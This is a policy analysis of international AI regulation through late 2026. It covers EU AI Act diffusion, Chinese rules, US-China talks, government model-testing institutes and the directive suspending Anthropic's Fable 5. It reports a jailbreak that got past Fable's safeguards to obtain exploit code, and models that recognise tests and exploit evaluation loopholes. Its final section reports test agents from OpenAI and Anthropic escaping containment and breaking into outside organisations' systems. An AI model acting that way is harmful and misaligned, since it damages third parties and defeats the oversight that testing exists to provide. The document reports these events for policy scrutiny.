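Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, found only two governments drafting frameworks similar to the EU's AI Act, Canada and Brazil. She also mentions Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the EU's, and Norway, which is incorporating the Act into its own law. Norway is a special case because it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members adopt most of the EU's single-market law in return for access to that market.

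In her article, Bologa summarises her study but doesn't explain how she chose the countries or how closely a law had to resemble the Act to count, so her figure is best read as an expert's judgement. It dates from soon after the Act was passed, and the four countries most often discussed as possible followers have since taken different approaches.

Canada's AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved its bill in December 2024, after industry had secured weaker provisions on high-risk systems. The lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 to promote research and encourage companies to cooperate with the government, but the law contains no penalties.

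South Korea has gone furthest of the four. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, although the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Bologa shows that the act is much lighter than the EU's law. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry and can choose to seek outside certification, whereas the EU requires extensive checks before launch. The highest Korean fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), compared with 7% of worldwide turnover in the EU for breaking one of the law's prohibitions.

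Most of this comparison concerns high-risk uses of AI, because the EU expected others to copy those rules. The record is different for duties on frontier developers, which several other governments have also adopted. South Korea's act also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and its implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as the American states do, rather than at the EU's level. California, New York and Illinois have comparable duties, though probably not because they copied the EU.

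Meanwhile, Colorado and the EU have both pulled back from rules on high-risk AI. Colorado replaced its 2024 law, the closest American counterpart to the EU's rules, two months before the EU postponed them. Counting the countries that copied the whole AI Act would miss the difference between high-risk rules and frontier duties, and would make the frontier duties look more isolated than they are.

Bologa suggests three reasons why governments held back. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one complicated text. The EU also moved before international bodies had agreed on principles. And the Act imposes heavy costs on companies before launch, while Japan and the UK let them release a product and monitor it. These reasons apply more to the high-risk rules than to the frontier duties, which cover a handful of companies that already did some of the required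 work. Bologa also thinks a serious accident could revive interest in the Act, because governments would want a law they could adopt quickly.

Companies may respond to the Act even where governments don't copy it. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of the companies that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But a company can mention a law without changing its products, and the figure doesn't show how many of the 3,000 mentioned the Act.

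### China's rules for one service at a time

China has regulated AI by type of service. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, lists rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. All build on earlier cybersecurity and privacy laws. Rules on labelling synthetic content followed in 2025. Amazon and Microsoft supported the CERRE project that produced the paper.

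China's latest rules cover services that interact with users as if they were human, such as AI companions, and took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported beforehand that two of China's largest technology companies were withdrawing such features (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). A draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 focused largely on emotional dependence. It would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over a conversation about suicide.

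These rules can be strict, and have led large companies to withdraw a product, but they have almost nothing in common with a duty to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Each new Chinese rule has therefore raised the demands on companies without bringing Chinese law closer to the frontier duties in the EU or California.

A general AI law might have narrowed the gap. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. Legislators instead added a short AI provision to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, that supports research and calls for stronger risk monitoring. CERRE's account of Chinese priorities suggests why a general law was delayed. A policy of August 2025 and the five-year plan of March 2026 both aim to spread AI through industry, farming, services and government, and CERRE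 finds that risk regulation is secondary in both. A broad statute could slow adoption across all these sectors, which a rule for one service would not do.

Chinese institutions have written about frontier risks in documents without legal force, so a regulator cannot fine a Chinese developer for ignoring them. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework discusses the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that proposes risk thresholds for frontier models. These documents use vocabulary close to that of Western safety frameworks.

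### Why the closed market matters

Companies that sell in two countries with different rules have a reason to ask both governments for a common standard. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so China's different rules don't add to their costs, and they have little reason to lobby for a common standard.

China can't influence these companies the way the EU can, because they have no sales in China to lose. The EU can press Chinese developers only to the extent that they sell in Europe, and much of what they offer abroad is open-weight models that people can run without the developers' involvement.

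CERRE argues that harmonised rules are valuable mainly because they allow technology to circulate, so a government that gives up on that trade has less need for them. It finds that China supports global AI governance under the United Nations but doesn't expressly call for the same policies everywhere. It also argues that American federal policy has moved closer to China's since mid-2025, because both governments now treat AI as a national contest and try to steer the whole industry, from chips to software. If so, they have converged on a strategy that makes common safety rules harder to agree on.

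Export controls separate the markets further. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. The difference between Chinese and American rules therefore looks likely to last, mostly because little commerce depends on removing it. Fear of an accident that harms them both could still bring the two governments together.

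### The US–China dialogue

The two governments acted on that fear in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. They announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Beijing said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

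On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

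Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Chinese account also includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These are principles, and neither side's reported account includes a shared test, a threshold for alerts or a new duty for developers.

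The planned US-China AI incident channel could affect domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. The US federal government has no such requirement for frontier developers. Until Congress passes one, the federal government would depend on voluntary reports, press coverage or reports made to California. California's 15-day deadline is far too long for an alert about an attack in progress, and its 24-hour rule would help only in some cases.

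This gives Washington a reason, separate from the dispute over state law, to want a federal reporting duty. The reason is weak so far because the channel may handle very few incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

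### Proposals for a global agreement

In late September, Finland and Norway proposed an international body to oversee AI safety, and another 20 countries signed the proposal, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026), a report in Armenian. The EU offered its support. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 29 September that the EU would keep seeking an agreement despite American opposition and would continue to apply its own rules in the meantime.

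EU officials thought the American midterm elections had made a deal on global AI rules more attainable, the Financial Times reported on 16 November in *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026). Uuk (2026) summarises the report in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with the new Congress, but said it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and several European campaign groups have urged the EU to back it.

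The elections probably help less than Brussels hopes. The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve them only by a two-thirds vote, or 67 votes if every senator takes part. Democrats won at least 56 seats. *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) says that Trump has threatened to veto even an ordinary law regulating AI. *Friendlier Congress, restless president*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, also predicts that the new Congress will have limited interest in foreign policy and limited power to constrain the president's.

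A smaller agreement is easier to imagine. CERRE recommends that the EU build a shared approach with "middle powers" such as the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore. Few frontier developers are based in those countries, so their governments could impose duties on American developers mainly by setting conditions on market access. Developers would lose more by leaving the combined market than by leaving the EU alone. But the governments would need to agree on what to require, and Japan and the UK have so far preferred lighter rules than the EU's.

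### Which way each change points

The table covers changes in law and official arrangements. A change counts as upward if it adds to what companies must do for safety.

| Change | Date | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI bill lapses | January 2025 | Neither, since no existing rule became weaker |
| Japan passes an AI law without penalties | May 2025 | Neither, or very slightly upward |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect | January 2026 | Upward, with a frontier duty like those elsewhere |
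| China's rules on human-like services take effect | July 2026 | Upward, but on a subject the frontier laws don't cover |
| EU postpones its high-risk rules | July 2026 | Downward, for 12 or 16 months |
| EU eases staff training and narrows "safety component" | July 2026 | Downward, with no end date |
| EU bans two kinds of sexual-image systems | Adopted July 2026, applies December 2026 | Upward |
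| EU starts enforcing its frontier duties | August 2026 | Upward, as scheduled in 2024 |
| US and China announce a dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Neither, until one of them adds a duty |
| US restricts remote access to advanced chips | November 2026 | Neither, since it limits who can use chips |

None of these changes loosened the rules for frontier models. The only rules loosened were the EU's wider AI rules, and no other government in the table responded by loosening its own. That is poor evidence for a race to the bottom. The changes that tightened rules don't show general convergence either, because China's concern a different subject and only South Korea's brought a new country closer to the duties that the EU and the American states impose on frontier developers.

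Dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can show that one government reacted to another. Draghi's report appeared two months before Trump won the 2024 election, so the Trump administration cannot have started the EU's concern with competitiveness, though it may have added to it. The date a law takes effect can also mislead, because the decision behind it is often much older. The Commission proposed the delay in the Omnibus in November 2025, before Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026. Lawmakers added the bans on sexual-image systems later, after the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, according to Help Net Security. That incident is a likelier cause of the bans than any foreign law.

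Several possible causes can also occur at about the same time. CERRE links shifts in position by the EU, the United States and China in early 2025 to Draghi's report, the incoming Trump administration and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. All three came within about five months, so we can't use their order to separate their effects. Konisky could detect American states reacting to one another because he had fifteen years of enforcement records to compare. The table has only ten changes in under two years, and three of them come from the Omnibus.

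## Government testing institutes and access to models

A government can test a frontier model without any law requiring it, if the developer agrees to give it access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American CAISI both test models this way. In the spring of 2026 the UK, which has no frontier AI law, had better access to Anthropic's Mythos than the European Commission had under the AI Act. In June the US government barred foreigners from the next version of Mythos within hours, and that version's public counterpart, Fable 5, went offline worldwide for eighteen days.

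### What a testing agreement provides

CAISI reached its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. CSIS's list of five developers with agreements does not include Meta or any Chinese company.

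*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that evaluators can test models before and after public release, and that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses to write attack code, evaluators learn something about its safeguards, but they need the less restricted version to find out what a thief, or a user who got past the safeguards, could do with the model.

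CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run on classified systems. The agreements cover national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so even a full set of CAISI results would leave out harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers.

The developer and the government both learn the results, but CAISI cannot stop a release. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". A developer that gets a bad result can add safeguards, delay the launch or release the model anyway, and the public may never learn of the result. NIST's announcement mentions no role for state attorneys general or foreign regulators, who might use the findings to check a developer's claims.

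### The June order on voluntary review

After Mythos, the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews and then dropped them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to National Law Review. An earlier draft of the executive order would have asked developers for 90 days of access. President Trump abandoned that draft in May, and the order he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

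*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a process in which agencies build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

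US agencies finalised the voluntary testing scheme in early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The secrecy has a defensible purpose, since a public hacking benchmark could help attackers and would let developers train for the test. But a foreign regulator cannot accept an American review in place of its own without knowing what the review measures.

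The section of the order that creates the review also rules out using it to set up a mandatory licence for new models. That limit applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on two models.

### Mythos and the European Commission

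Anthropic released the first version, Mythos Preview, on a restricted basis through a programme called Project Glasswing. In May, UK AISI was the only authority in Europe that had tested it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called them good exchanges but said it was too early to speculate about access. He avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked for access, so the delay in getting it does not prove that Anthropic refused.

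OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission access to a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission welcomed the offer but had not decided who would use the model. Regnier named the EU's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office and the department that contains the AI Office as candidates. He gave no details of how they would keep it secure. A developer with a dangerous model could reasonably want security arrangements settled before giving access, but could also use this concern as an excuse for delay.

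The Decoder says the gap in power between AI companies and European regulators is growing, and that Europe's lack of frontier developers makes it worse. That lack can't explain why the UK got better access, because Anthropic isn't a British company either. UK AISI had been testing models since 2023, so it had staff and procedures in place. It also had no power to fine companies. A company may be more willing to show its most dangerous model to an adviser than to a regulator that will soon be able to penalise it.

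The Commission's enforcement powers began in August. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model, including the source code, if documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing and fine a provider that refuses access.

| | UK AISI | CAISI agreements | June order | EU AI Office |
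|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Developer's consent | Written agreement | Voluntary scheme | Statute |
| When testing can happen | Before or after release | Before or after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | During an investigation of a model covered by the Act |
| Fine for refusing | None | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company |
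| After a bad result | Developer decides | Developer decides, unless another agency has power to act | As for CAISI | Commission can demand corrections or restrict the model in the EU |

The EU therefore has a right to investigate, but not to routinely examine every model before launch, so it still depends on developers' cooperation for early access. Its power is least certain over a model like Mythos Preview. If a developer shares a model only with a few American partners, it may not have placed the model on the EU market, and the Act's duties may not apply.

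### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Before launch, testers from the US government, UK AISI and private organisations joined Anthropic's own staff in trying to break those safeguards, spending thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

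Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States.

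CSIS describes the people affected as non-US citizens, which is slightly too broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules the letter relied on exclude lawful residents of the United States. A German engineer with permanent residence in California, for example, could still have used Fable. The rules do cover companies and other bodies incorporated abroad, so a bank in Frankfurt could not have used it.

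The directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, though it did not order the company to cut off Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Developers that can offer different features in different countries may still be unable to sort users by citizenship at short notice.

Foreign governments lost access too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Members of Congress understood the measure as a worldwide licence requirement, according to a letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Read literally, the measure would have covered both a British official testing Fable and an ordinary customer in London. UK AISI had done its pre-launch work by then, but Anthropic would have needed a licence before UK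 AISI could retest the model.

### The evidence behind the directive

The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

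Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

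Testing before release did not settle whether Fable was safe enough to sell. The US government had taken part in the tests, yet one company's report three days after launch was enough to make the government withdraw the model. New evidence can justify a new decision, but nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak would have to be for the government to act.

Anthropic and its partners have since proposed a scale that would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first criterion because other models could do the same work. That score would also fall as other companies released more capable models with weak safeguards, even if the jailbreak itself had not changed. Google's reasoning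 about its competitors' safeguards has the same weakness.

### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department's legal authority was uncertain. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell one company in confidence that it now needs an export licence. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, yet applied the requirement to all foreign nationals.

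Export law can also apply inside the United States when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that using Fable meets that test. A customer gets answers to prompts but never sees the model's weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train its own model (distillation). The essay finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat releasing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Lawfare was more favourable to the government and considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

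A company sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, so the case was no longer urgent. The doubts are weaker for access to a model's weights, which a foreign institute might want most. Handing over weights probably is a release of technology, as the Harvard Law Review essay accepts. US law may therefore give Washington its clearest control over foreign testing that uses the weights, which is the deepest form.

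### How the directive ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners", as Reddie reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Anthropic first restored access for American organisations, and was still working with the government on access for international partners when the remaining controls ended on 30 June. Fable became available again worldwide the next day.

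By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't mention any foreign institute taking part in this retest.

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for promises to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic separately promised designated US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, a large amount of computing power, and technical staff to work alongside government evaluators. It presents these commitments partly as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, but they came at the end of a dispute in which the government had taken the company's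 newest product off the market.

American developers' voluntary agreements with CAISI may be more durable than their legal terms suggest. CAISI cannot fine a company that ends its agreement, but its parent department has shown that it can halt a model's sales. The government may not even need a formal order. According to DW, it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Developers have to consider these possibilities when deciding whether to cooperate. This pressure does not help the UK or the EU secure access to models.

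Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with a fair and transparent process. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would create part of such a process. Developers would have to give the NSA access before release, and the agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Companies would get a timetable instead of a 90-minute warning. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

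### CAISI under a new name

The government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn. It remains part of NIST, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by PBS News. A testing institute's findings are less useful to other governments if political staff can influence them before anyone else sees them.

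Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which appears to draw on the same investigation, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its regular safety assessments and has no permanent director. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The article puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, a tenth of what the Great American AI Act would have authorised.

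The centre has continued some of its work. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test developed under a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test's 600 questions. The best model got roughly 67% right. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Several regulators could use a result like this, because the chemistry is the same in every jurisdiction.

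### Accepting another institute's test

If institutes accepted one another's results, a developer could go through one demanding evaluation instead of several. Mutual recognition would also help governments that lack the staff or the access to test a model themselves. But it requires different institutes to get similar results when they test the same model, and their early joint work suggests that this is difficult. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for their international network. They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages, and reported that even minor differences in method could affect the results.

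Institutes can reach different results on the same model because they allow it different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a simulated cyberattack in 5% of attempts. An institute that gives it one attempt will usually record a failure. An institute that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record a success about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With fifty attempts, the figure rises to 92%. Even if all three results are reported accurately, a regulator that accepts one without knowing the number of attempts could badly misjudge the risk.

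Tests are also becoming harder to trust. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. Two institutes using the same method would probably miss the same ability, so some duplicated testing is worthwhile when the institutes use different methods.

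The simplest way for governments to share testing would be to accept another institute's findings, as aviation authorities largely do with one another's certificates. The 737 MAX showed how this can spread one authority's mistakes to others. With AI, a government would also depend on the other institute's choice of which risks to test. The European Commission, for example, could not satisfy its own law with American findings that did not cover manipulation.

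Institutes could instead share the underlying data and let each government draw its own conclusion, which avoids the problem of differing thresholds. But the data may contain trade secrets or classified material, and a test loses its value once developers can train on it. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private to prevent such training. A foreign regulator would have to either trust a score on questions it had not seen or receive the questions and increase the risk of a leak.

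A third possibility is for the institutes to divide the work. One could lead on cyberattacks, for example, and another on biological weapons, while the rest repeat a sample of each test. This would make good use of scarce experts and catch some errors. But every participant would need access to the model, and the June directive showed that one government can cut off all the others' access in an evening. An agreement between the institutes would therefore need an export licence arranged in advance, or an exemption for allied evaluators.

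Common technical standards would help any of these arrangements. Anthropic has promised to work with the US government and other companies on a shared, voluntary evaluation standard, and hopes it could become a template for international coordination. Developers know a great deal about testing, so their help is valuable. But if they and one government write the standard, other governments may see little reason to accept it in place of their own rules.

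### Evaluators inside the company

Developers could also embed outside evaluators permanently in their companies. These evaluators could follow a model through training and watch how staff used it. The June order's 30-day window, by contrast, opens only when a developer is preparing to share a model, so evaluators relying on it would not see models that a developer keeps for itself. Continuous access would also make it harder for a developer to show evaluators a carefully chosen version of a model.

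Anthropic has promised to put its own staff beside government evaluators. They can help the government get the most out of a model, which makes a test more realistic, but they may also learn how the test works. Government evaluators embedded in a company would face a related danger, because after years among its staff they could come to share its assumptions. If their access rested only on a pledge, the company could end it just when they found something serious. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period and let them report directly to a regulator would be much stronger.

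So far, the institutes have done more to inform their own governments than to link the separate regulatory regimes. In May, UK AISI had experience with Mythos that the Commission needed, but an institute that receives a model in confidence generally can't share its findings without the developer's consent. Now that the Commission can impose fines, developers have more reason to withhold that consent or to tell the institute less.

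## How regulators handled the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during security tests.

Several authorities had reason to act. Both developers are based in California. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said that AI agents had attacked European, Australian and American sites (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The Commission was also about to gain the power to fine developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

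### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report, and said so publicly the next day. American investigators therefore had the complaint for at least four days before anyone identified a likely attacker.

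A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo 2026, Reuters). If OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, it told the Commission within about a day. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The intrusions by Anthropic's models had gone unnoticed for much longer. They dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 140,000 of its test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, because these deadlines start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident.

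| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From April | Claude models enter three organisations' systems during tests |
| May | OpenAI agents use RubyGems, an online software registry |
| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI agents leave their test environment and attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI identifies itself, having told the Commission first |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three intrusions, having told the Commission first |
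| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |
| 24 August | The Commission sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | Outside researchers reveal the RubyGems incident |
| 30 September | A US official confirms a federal inquiry into AI developers |
| 6 November | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic questions about specific incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies |

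### The Commission's requests for information

The best date for the Commission's first use of its new powers is 24 August, which comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the AI Office. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. Mondaq's date may reflect a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, described in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

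Most of the requests concerned copyright. A smaller group of developers had to answer questions about safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. These are general compliance questions, and a developer could have answered them without mentioning Hugging Face.

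The letters were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler notes. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another and fine the company if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine, according to Mondaq.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November it sent both companies a second set of questions, about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its security and risk assessment in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

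Fifteen weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission, the regulator with the strongest powers, was still asking how many incidents had occurred. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon why it needed to ask more questions (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

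The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It has officially confirmed only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. The Commission already has a procedure for such a case, because a regulation on how it evaluates models and conducts fining proceedings took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It is also building secure facilities to test models itself, etailment reports.

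The Commission also has a political reason for caution. Soares recounts that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Fining an American AI developer could bring similar threats. But campaigners quoted in the same article expect the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, so a long delay could also do harm if it led developers to expect little from the Commission.

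### Whether EU law covers a model in testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that the text doesn't make clear what happens when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were all being tested when they reached outside systems.

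Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the Act's reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, though developers may not have to report future incidents.

There are at least three arguments for applying the Act. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the developers may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The last argument relies on Article 55, which covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling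 or using it.

| Argument for applying the Act | What it would cover | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One of the models was already on sale | Tests that include a released model | An intrusion by unreleased models alone |
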